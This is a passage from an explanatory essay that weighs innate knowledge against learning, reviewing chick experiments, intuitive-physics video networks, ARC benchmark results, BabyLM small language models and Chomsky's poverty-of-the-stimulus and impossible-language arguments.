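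The second experiment is particularly hard for an empiricist to explain. A learner that got its beliefs about objects from what it saw should have learned that they jump about. The chicks must have had their knowledge before hatching, and they kept it despite contrary evidence. This doesn't prove that human babies have the same knowledge, since they are born far less mature than chicks. But Spelke cites a sign that the two share a mechanism. Newborn babies see a partly hidden rod as one object only if it moves in rapid jumps, the kind of motion that an old part of the brain beneath the cortex responds to.

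In a commentary on Spelke's book, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution does not explain how it develops in an individual. Spelke tentatively suggests that the brain might rehearse the movements of solid objects before birth. Something similar happens in mice that have never seen anything, whose eyes send signals to the brain that resemble what an animal sees when it walks. If the brain does rehearse objects in this way, it would be learning from examples that evolution had provided, much as engineers train a network on simulated scenes. Nobody has yet observed such a rehearsal for objects.

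### Learning physics from video

Chicks show that an animal can start with a concept of objects. To find out whether a machine must start with one too, researchers have adapted the test used on infants. They show a network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measure its prediction error, treating a larger error as surprise.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, trained a network called PLATO on simple animations. From the equivalent of 28 hours of video, it learned five rules: objects persist, move continuously, are solid, keep their shape and colour, and don't change direction for no reason. But its designers supplied the outline of each object in every picture, kept track of which object was which, and made the network predict object by object. Networks that treated each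 picture as a whole learned much less from the same animations. The experiment therefore supports Marcus on one point, because building in objects helped a great deal with this little data. However, PLATO learned the rules about how objects behave, which Spelke also considers innate, without having them built in.

Three years later, a network managed without the outlines. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. It learns to turn video into lists of numbers, and it predicts the numbers for the missing parts instead of every dot of colour. This lets it ignore details that no one could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

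V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on a test set called IntPhys, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It scored 66 and 62 per cent on two other sets. Networks that predicted the pixels themselves, and language models that accept video, did little better than chance. Garrido and colleagues say the result challenges the idea that core knowledge needs to be "hardwired". That is fair for a machine and for the easier videos, but V-JEPA's scores on the other two sets are far from the reliable knowledge of a chick.

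*IntPhys 2* (2025) made the test harder by using more complex scenes in virtual environments. It covers four rules: objects persist, don't change, move continuously and are solid. People got almost everything right, while most models performed at chance. One reason may be that the older test's scenes are so simple that a network can do well by following a few shapes, whereas a baby can follow a ball across a cluttered kitchen. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

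More video may not be enough to teach machines intuitive physics, even if it is more realistic. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a December 2025 paper, reports that training a V-JEPA network on recordings from cameras worn on young children's heads did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2. Nativists can attribute this to a lack of innate structure, and empiricists to a lack of touch and action, since a child who looks at a cup can also pick it up and drop it. The experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

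### What networks learn through a child's eyes

Head cameras are still the best way to give a network the kind of data a child gets. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on recordings from three young children, using general-purpose learning methods and no labels. The networks learned to tell many kinds of everyday things apart. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Orhan and Lake trained newer networks on 200 hours of video from one child. On average, the best ones reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Other networks learned to fill in the hidden part of an object, getting the rough outline, colour and texture right but not the finer detail.

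In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network to match pictures with what people were saying at the time. They used 61 hours of one child's recordings, made when the child was 6 to 25 months old. Shown four pictures and a word such as "ball", the network chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* reports similar learning from the recordings of all three children and with several network designs.

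These networks differ in how much structure their designers built in. The last column converts each network's data into the time an infant awake ten hours a day would take to see as much.

| Network | What its designers built in | Training data | Infant's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | Outlines of objects, and prediction object by object | 28 hours of simple animations | 3 days |
| V-JEPA, in the smallest successful test | Division of video into patches, and prediction of summaries instead of pictures | About a week of ordinary video | 17 days |
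| Orhan and Lake's networks | Convolution or division into patches | 200 hours from one child | 20 days |
| Vong's network | The same, and matching of pictures with words | 61 hours from one child | 6 days |

A five-month-old has been awake for roughly 1,500 hours, so these networks did not need more video than a child sees. However, V-JEPA did best with far more, and networks usually go through the same recordings many times, which no child can do. Only PLATO had a built-in concept of an object. The networks other than PLATO and V-JEPA learned to recognize objects, but a learner can tell a ball from a shoe without knowing that the ball still exists after it rolls under the sofa.

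The closest comparison between a network and an animal comes from Wood's laboratory. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood recreated the chambers in which they had raised chicks in a video game engine, recorded what a chick would see there and trained vision transformers on the recordings. A chick raised with a single object can recognize it from new angles, and the transformers learned to do the same from the same restricted views. Vision transformers have very little built-in structure specific to images, so this is good evidence that recognition doesn't require much innate structure. Chicks raised in the chamber with the jumping objects did not come to expect the jumps, but a network that learns only from what it sees should. Nobody has shown that a network trained there would still expect the objects to stay put.

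### Learning by exploring

Another difference between the head-camera networks and children is that the networks did not choose what they saw. When a child turned to look at the dog, the network was only given the recording. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks this ability to choose is a large part of what machines lack. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) makes her case with stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a "digital child". In the stone soup folk tale, travellers offer to make soup from a stone, and the villagers end up supplying the vegetables. Gopnik has used it to argue that language models owe much of their ability to the people who wrote their training text and graded their answers.

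Alison Gopnik thinks children experiment on the world. Her group often uses a box that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. In a 2014 study with Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers and Thomas Griffiths, some participants saw evidence that the box needed two blocks at once. Four- and five-year-olds were more likely to work this out than adults, who tended to keep to the more usual idea that one block is enough. Gopnik connects this to a problem engineers know well, which is when to explore and when to use what one has already learned. She thinks a long childhood, in which adults provide food and safety, gives people time to explore.

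Spelke's core knowledge account explains children's fast learning by what they know at the start, while the competing account explains it by the data they gather through exploration. The two are compatible, and both apply to Stahl and Feigenson's infants, whose expectations determined which experiments they did.

There is some direct evidence that children's choices produce good data for learning. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes work by the psychologist Chen Yu, who fits toddlers and their parents with eye trackers. When a parent and child read a picture book together, the child's pointing clarified a word's meaning more than the parent's did. Yu's group also trained networks to recognize objects from the toddlers' and parents' points of view, and the networks learned better from what the toddlers saw. Toddlers hold objects close, so each one fills more of their view, and they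 turn objects around to see them from unusual angles. Engineers could copy this by letting a robot or a simulated agent choose its own views, which is close to what Dupoux and colleagues have proposed.

### Chollet's puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet has turned core knowledge into a test for machines. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns "experience and priors into skill at previously unknown tasks". Priors are what the learner has before it starts learning. If a learner with AlphaZero's priors played chess as well as AlphaZero after a thousand games, instead of 44 million, it would be much more intelligent by this definition.

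To compare people and machines fairly, one would therefore have to give them the same priors and tasks that are new to both. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. They assume only what he takes to be innate in people, namely ideas about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, which he drew largely from Spelke. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and asks for the "after" grid in a new case. This is a simplified version of one of them, with R for red and B for blue:

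```
Before         After
. R R . .      . . . . .
. R . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . R R . .
. . . . .      . R . . .
. B B . .      . B B . .
. B B . .      . B B . .
```

In the other examples, the red shape starts to the left or right of the blue square. Most people soon see that the red shape slides towards the blue square until they touch. To see this, they have to treat the three red squares as one object that keeps its shape as it moves and stops when it meets something solid. With ten possible colours, there are 10³⁰ ways to fill a grid of 30 squares, so a program without these concepts has little chance of guessing the right one.

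Chollet's organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the goal by experimenting, so it tests something closer to what Gopnik studies.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry: about 20% |
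| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3: 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner: 24.03% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner: 91.25% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner: 72.56% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a special setup. The large commercial models score higher than the contest programs because the contest programs run offline on limited hardware.

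These results show that systems based on neural networks can do more than repeat what they have memorized. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the position. This is also relevant to the argument about symbols, because the model used them although nobody had built in a system of rules for the games.

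A typical contest entry depends more openly on symbols. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of a language model write, test and revise small programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the copies keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. The network proposes each guess, and the program interpreter checks it exactly, as Lean does in mathematics.

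High scores are much weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, since he wanted to control what the test-taker already knew. Today's models are trained on more text than any person could read in many lifetimes, including a great deal about puzzles and games, and contest entrants can also train their systems on practice puzzles. The score also leaves out cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

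The score also depends on the setup around the model. The same model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when it kept its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model. People keep their memories from one move to the next, so the setup that preserves reasoning seems the fairer comparison.

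*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different doubt, that ARC may measure skill at one class of puzzle, not general intelligence. It was easier to believe that ARC measured general intelligence when machines failed at its puzzles and people found them easy. A model that now outperforms most people on ARC-AGI-3 can still be worse than a child at tidying a room.

One of the smallest entries is especially informative about core knowledge. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone, with no text or video, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Its designer built in little besides the layout of the grids, so it must have learned something that works like the idea of an object from about a thousand puzzles. People wrote those puzzles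 to use that idea, though, so its data were far richer in objects that behave predictably than anything a baby sees.

ARC tests only whether a system can use such ideas, so it cannot show where they come from. A chick has them when it hatches, Astra could have got them from text and pictures, and Vakde's network learned them from the puzzles. A more informative test would give ARC-AGI-3 to a network trained only on what children see and do, because that network would have had to learn its idea of an object from the same experience as an infant without innate knowledge.

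## Learning a language from as many words as a child hears

By about the age of five, nearly all children speak the language around them fluently, although hardly anyone teaches them its grammar. Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that the speech children hear is not enough to teach them that grammar. He thinks they are born with constraints on what a human language can be, which he calls universal grammar. Language models now write fluent English without such constraints, but they learn from far more words than a child hears.

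### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known example is how English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could guess that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, or that it is to move the "is" of the main clause. To apply the second rule to "The man who is tall is happy", the child must treat "the man who is tall" as a single unit.

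| Statement | Moving the first "is" | Moving the main clause's "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The man is happy | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The man is sure that Ann is ill | Is the man sure that Ann is ill? | Is the man sure that Ann is ill? |
| The man who is tall is happy | Is the man who tall is happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |

Only sentences like the last one distinguish the two rules. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus goes like this:

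1. Nearly everything a child hears fits both rules.
2. Questions that would rule out moving the first "is" are so rare that a child might never hear one.
3. Children hear correct sentences, but nobody gives them a list of incorrect ones.
4. Children still settle on the main-clause rule.
5. So something in the child, and not in the speech, favours rules about structure.

Linguists have disputed how rare the telling questions are. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz pointed out in 2002 that parents do say things like "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", which fits only the main-clause rule. In the same year Julie Legate and Charles Yang examined recordings of two children at home and found that fewer than one in a thousand questions were of this kind. They thought this was too few to explain how early children learn the rule.

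Children may not always get it right, either. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had three- to five-year-olds question a Jabba the Hutt doll, with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The children made many mistakes, often saying "is" twice, but none moved the wrong "is" to the front. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues found that children occasionally do make that mistake. A theory of language learning still has to explain why it is rare.

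### A bias towards structure and a bias for language

If the argument works, it shows that children have a bias towards structure, which should not be controversial because every learner needs some bias. Chomsky also claims that the bias is innate and specific to language, and this needs separate evidence. People group things into units outside language too. Someone solving the Tower of Hanoi treats the top two disks as one obstacle, and a child who applied the same habit to sentences would prefer the main-clause rule without any inborn knowledge of grammar.

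Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier showed in 2011 how this could work. Their Bayesian learner scored whole grammars on simplicity and on how well they fitted transcripts of speech to one child. Some grammars treated sentences as strings of words, and others built them from phrases inside phrases. The phrase-based grammars scored higher, and the best of them produced the right questions although the transcripts contained no examples of that kind. The learner could use every sentence it heard as evidence about structure, so the lack of such questions mattered much less than Chomsky supposed. But the researchers had included phrase-based grammars among the options, and a nativist can ask where a child gets them.

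Neural networks allow a more direct test, because a standard transformer isn't given grammars to choose from. If one learned the main-clause rule from what a child hears, that would show the rule can be learned without a bias specific to language. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the transformer might lack a general preference for nested structure, or something else that children have, rather than a bias specific to language.

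### The gap in words

Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person needs 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language. Developers routinely train large language models on trillions of tokens, at least ten thousand times as much. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear a trillion.

Estimates of how many words children hear vary widely. For people who do not read, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank (2023) calculated a lower bound of about 6 million words by the age of five and 30 million by twenty. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, use a figure of about 50 million by the age of five. This difference is small compared with the trillions of words used to train some large language models.

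The gap appeared in the news in 2026 as an "MIT report". Kadish (2026), in *Well, What Do You Know, There Is Hope for Humanity After All*, wrote that MIT had found children still beat AI at learning a language, and described AI as "still essentially mute". The source is a 24 August feature in the magazine *MIT Technology Review*, not a study. Its opening lines, which appear in WorldPing's *Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why*, say that for 100,000 years only a human child could learn a human language to perfect fluency, and then add "Now there are two". Kadish quoted the sentence about the child but left out the next one. The feature's point was that machines have become fluent but need far more data than children do.

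Frank, interviewed for *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), said toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas "if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator". GPT-2 dates from 2019, and researchers have since found better ways to train models on little text.

Networks also need less text to learn grammar than the training totals of large models suggest. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues found that models learn most of the grammar that standard tests measure from 10 to 100 million words, but need billions for common sense and other knowledge. Large models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child does.

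### The BabyLM competitions

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers supply a collection of text. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), it contains about 29 million words of transcribed talk with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of simplified Wikipedia and 9 million of adult conversation.

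Entrants can use other text within the word limit, so the data are often less childlike than the name suggests. The 2024 winner took two thirds of its words from educational web pages and from textbook-style writing produced by a larger language model. Bazin and colleagues estimate that only about 10 per cent was speech directed at children. The models also train on their text several times, and the organizers did not limit this until 2025, when they set a maximum of ten passes.

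The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people choose the expected sentence a little under 90 per cent of the time, and the majority's choice is the expected one for 96 per cent of pairs. The 2023 winner scored 80 per cent after training on 10 million words. The 2024 winner scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, close to an individual person's score.

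In 2025 the organizers reported an average over grammar, language understanding and knowledge of the world, so the scores are lower and cannot be compared with scores on BLiMP alone. They also retrained the design that won in 2024 under the new limit.

| 2025 average on language tasks | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Best new competition entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| 2024 winning design, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
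| GPT-2 design | 49.1 | 55.4 |

New entrants narrowly beat the older design on the smaller amount of text but lost to it on the larger amount. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round, which should help to show whether a design that works well for English also works well for other languages.

Changes to the network's design or its training task have helped most. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. Models based on a design called BERT learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. The 2024 winner was trained on both tasks. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) recommend that anyone working with little data start with LTG-BERT, the BERT-style design on which the 2023 winner was based. One of the 2025 winners was trained by repeatedly selecting blanks that were hard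 for the network to fill.

Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by giving the network simple sentences before complex ones, but this has not reliably helped. Ordering the kinds of words the network learns has worked better in at least one case. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a group whose model improved in several languages when it learned to fill in nouns and verbs before words such as "the" and "and".

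Frank has suggested that children might need fewer words because they already have concepts to attach them to, because they see what people are talking about, and because people respond to them. None of these advantages is a bias specific to language. BabyLM entrants have tried giving models the last two, with disappointing results so far. In 2025 the only entry trained on pictures and text did worse than the organizers' own models, and models that got feedback from a larger "teacher" model did worse than the best models trained on text alone. But these are weak tests of Frank's idea. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a parent holding up a cup, and the teachers had been trained on an enormous amount of text.

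### Which questions the small models ask

On BLiMP, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights that was trained on trillions of words. BLiMP therefore can't measure most of what the extra words provide. It mainly tests common features of grammar, while the argument about children depends on rare ones.

Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested the original example in 2023. They trained two kinds of network, a transformer and an older recurrent design, on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. Both networks learned to predict this speech well, but the questions they produced fitted a rule of moving the first "is" better than a rule of moving the "is" of the main clause. In 2026 Xiulin Yang and colleagues built a test from the kinds of sentence that linguists cite in this argument. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million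 words scored 65 per cent overall but did barely better than guessing on questions. Training on 50 million words or on a different mixture of text did not improve its results on questions.

Another study by Nur Lan and colleagues used sentences like "Which article did you file without reading?", where "article" is the object of both verbs. Networks trained on the children's transcripts could hardly tell these from ungrammatical versions such as "Which article did you file the report without reading?" This result is weaker evidence, because few people would expect a five-year-old to have mastered such sentences either.

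A general test of the bias works like the table of questions above. Researchers train a model to sort sentences for which two rules give the same answer, then test it on sentences for which they differ. One might be a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other a structural rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries in the 2023 competition followed the surface rule, including the winner on 10 million words, but the winner on 100 million words leaned slightly towards the structural one. When Alex Warstadt and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a larger BERT-style model, on increasing amounts of text, it preferred structural rules with some regularity only after about 30 billion words.

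A network can acquire something like the child's bias from language alone, which weakens the claim that the bias must be innate in any learner of language. But the network needs at least 300 times as many words as a child does, and this suggests that children start with something the networks lack.

Whatever leads a learner to the structural rule might not be very specific. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on small sets of invented English-like sentences and found that those trained to predict the next word consistently chose the structural rule. They tended to choose it when a grammar with nested phrases was the simplest account of the sentences, which fits Goldblum and colleagues' view that networks prefer simple patterns. But the invented sentences were far tidier than everyday conversation.

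BabyLM models also do better on some parts of grammar than the results for questions suggest. "She was so tired that she sat down" and "She was so glad that you came" look alike, but only in the first does the feeling cause what follows "that". *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tested how well models from the 2024 competition had learned a wide range of grammatical patterns like these, and found that they had learned even some that look identical.

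Bazin and colleagues conclude that these small models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, as some linguists have claimed they do, nor prove it. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they trained on talk with children or on Wikipedia, and across studies more childlike data gave no consistent benefit. Bazin and colleagues think this shows that the networks learn differently from children, for whom the kind of speech ought to matter. That inference is less secure than their first conclusion because, as they acknowledge, Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.

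### Whether the gap shows missing innate biases

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* in 2025 that the successes and failures of neural networks together show the importance of innate linguistic biases in people. He reasons that if a network needs thousands of times more language than a child to reach similar fluency, it lacks a bias that the child has. He also doubts claims that some networks learn from as much language as a child hears, because they train on the same data many times and the tests they pass are weak.

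Griffiths and colleagues agree that the gap reflects missing biases but leave open whether those biases are specific to language. They point out that a network can get biases from pretraining. Unlike a network starting from scratch, a pretrained model learns new tasks from a few examples, as a child does. Like Zador, some empiricists therefore compare pretraining with evolution.

Bowers rejects this comparison, and for language he has a good case. People inherit no knowledge of English, and whatever they do inherit has to fit into their genome. A pretrained model has read billions of English sentences before its first test of English. A fairer experiment would pretrain a network only on other languages and then give it 50 million words of English. If it learned English as a child does, one could say that it had acquired a general readiness for language, though from far more data than any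 genome could store.

Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths gave a network practice at learning many tiny invented languages, drawn from a Bayesian model that favours simple structural patterns, before training it on about 8 million words of speech to children. The practice made it much better at learning new invented languages from a few examples, and slightly better at English. This shows that researchers can give an ordinary network a bias for structure without writing in any rules, but the small gain on English means that this particular bias helps only a little in learning a real language from so few words.

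Frank notes that a model trained on a human amount of text also cannot learn from instructions at all, while a child who has heard much less language than average can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. This difference is easy to miss when counting grammar errors. It led the BabyLM organizers to give up on testing models with prompts. They cite a finding that induction heads, the copying components that support this kind of learning, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the larger BabyLM allowance. A bias towards grammatical structure alone would not obviously enable a model to learn from instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* describes a 2025 framework that attributes children's advantage to how they learn from their input rather than how much of it they receive.

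### Impossible languages

Chomsky has another objection to language models, which would apply even if they needed no more words than a child. In a 2023 *New York Times* article, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that such models learn, with equal ease, real languages and languages that people could never acquire. If so, he thinks, we can learn nothing about human language from them, because a theory of human language should explain why we have these languages and not others.

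Linguists cite rules that count words as an example of what is impossible in a human language. No known language makes a sentence negative by putting "no" after the third word. In a 2003 brain-scanning study, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese along with invented counting rules. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for grammar, increased with practice only for the real rules. Adults can evidently work out a counting rule as a puzzle, so "impossible" has to mean something like "not learnable in the way children learn their native language". Testing this directly would require raising a child on an invented language, which would be unethical.

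Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim on networks in 2024. They altered the 100 million words of the BabyLM collection to make impossible languages, and trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on each. In some languages they shuffled the words of every sentence. In others they replaced verb endings with a marker, which in one version came four words after the verb. "She walks slowly to the old shop" would become "She walk slowly to the old S shop", where S marks a singular subject. GPT-2 learned all of the impossible languages less well than the English it was compared with. The difference was large for the shuffled languages and small when the marker came four words after the verb.

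The shuffled languages barely test Chomsky's claim, because a ten-word sentence has 3.6 million possible orders and no learner can predict a random one. The counting rule is the relevant test, and GPT-2 did learn that impossible language, only somewhat less well than the version used for comparison. Tim Hunter also objected that the comparison version put the marker right next to the verb, so it involved no phrase structure. The experiment therefore compared a short distance with a longer one, whereas Chomsky's claim is about counting and structure.

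Later studies have given mixed results. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to twelve languages and found that GPT-2 mostly learned a real language more easily than its impossible counterparts, though some impossible languages were easier than some real ones. That year Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider range of languages and alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. Bowers and Jeff Mitchell had already found in 2020 that older recurrent networks could learn to match verbs with their subjects in sentence structures that no human language has.

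The experiments show that Chomsky was wrong to say that networks have no preference at all, at least for the languages Kallini and Yang tested. He was closer to the truth about its strength, since the preference is weak. All the experiments used small versions of GPT-2, so the results may not hold for other designs.

A general learner could master a language whose rules depend on counting words. This does not affect whether it can learn to form English questions correctly, but it matters a great deal for explaining why no known language has such rules. Innate constraints are one possible explanation. Another is that speakers would often lose count while talking, so such a rule would probably not survive many generations of use.
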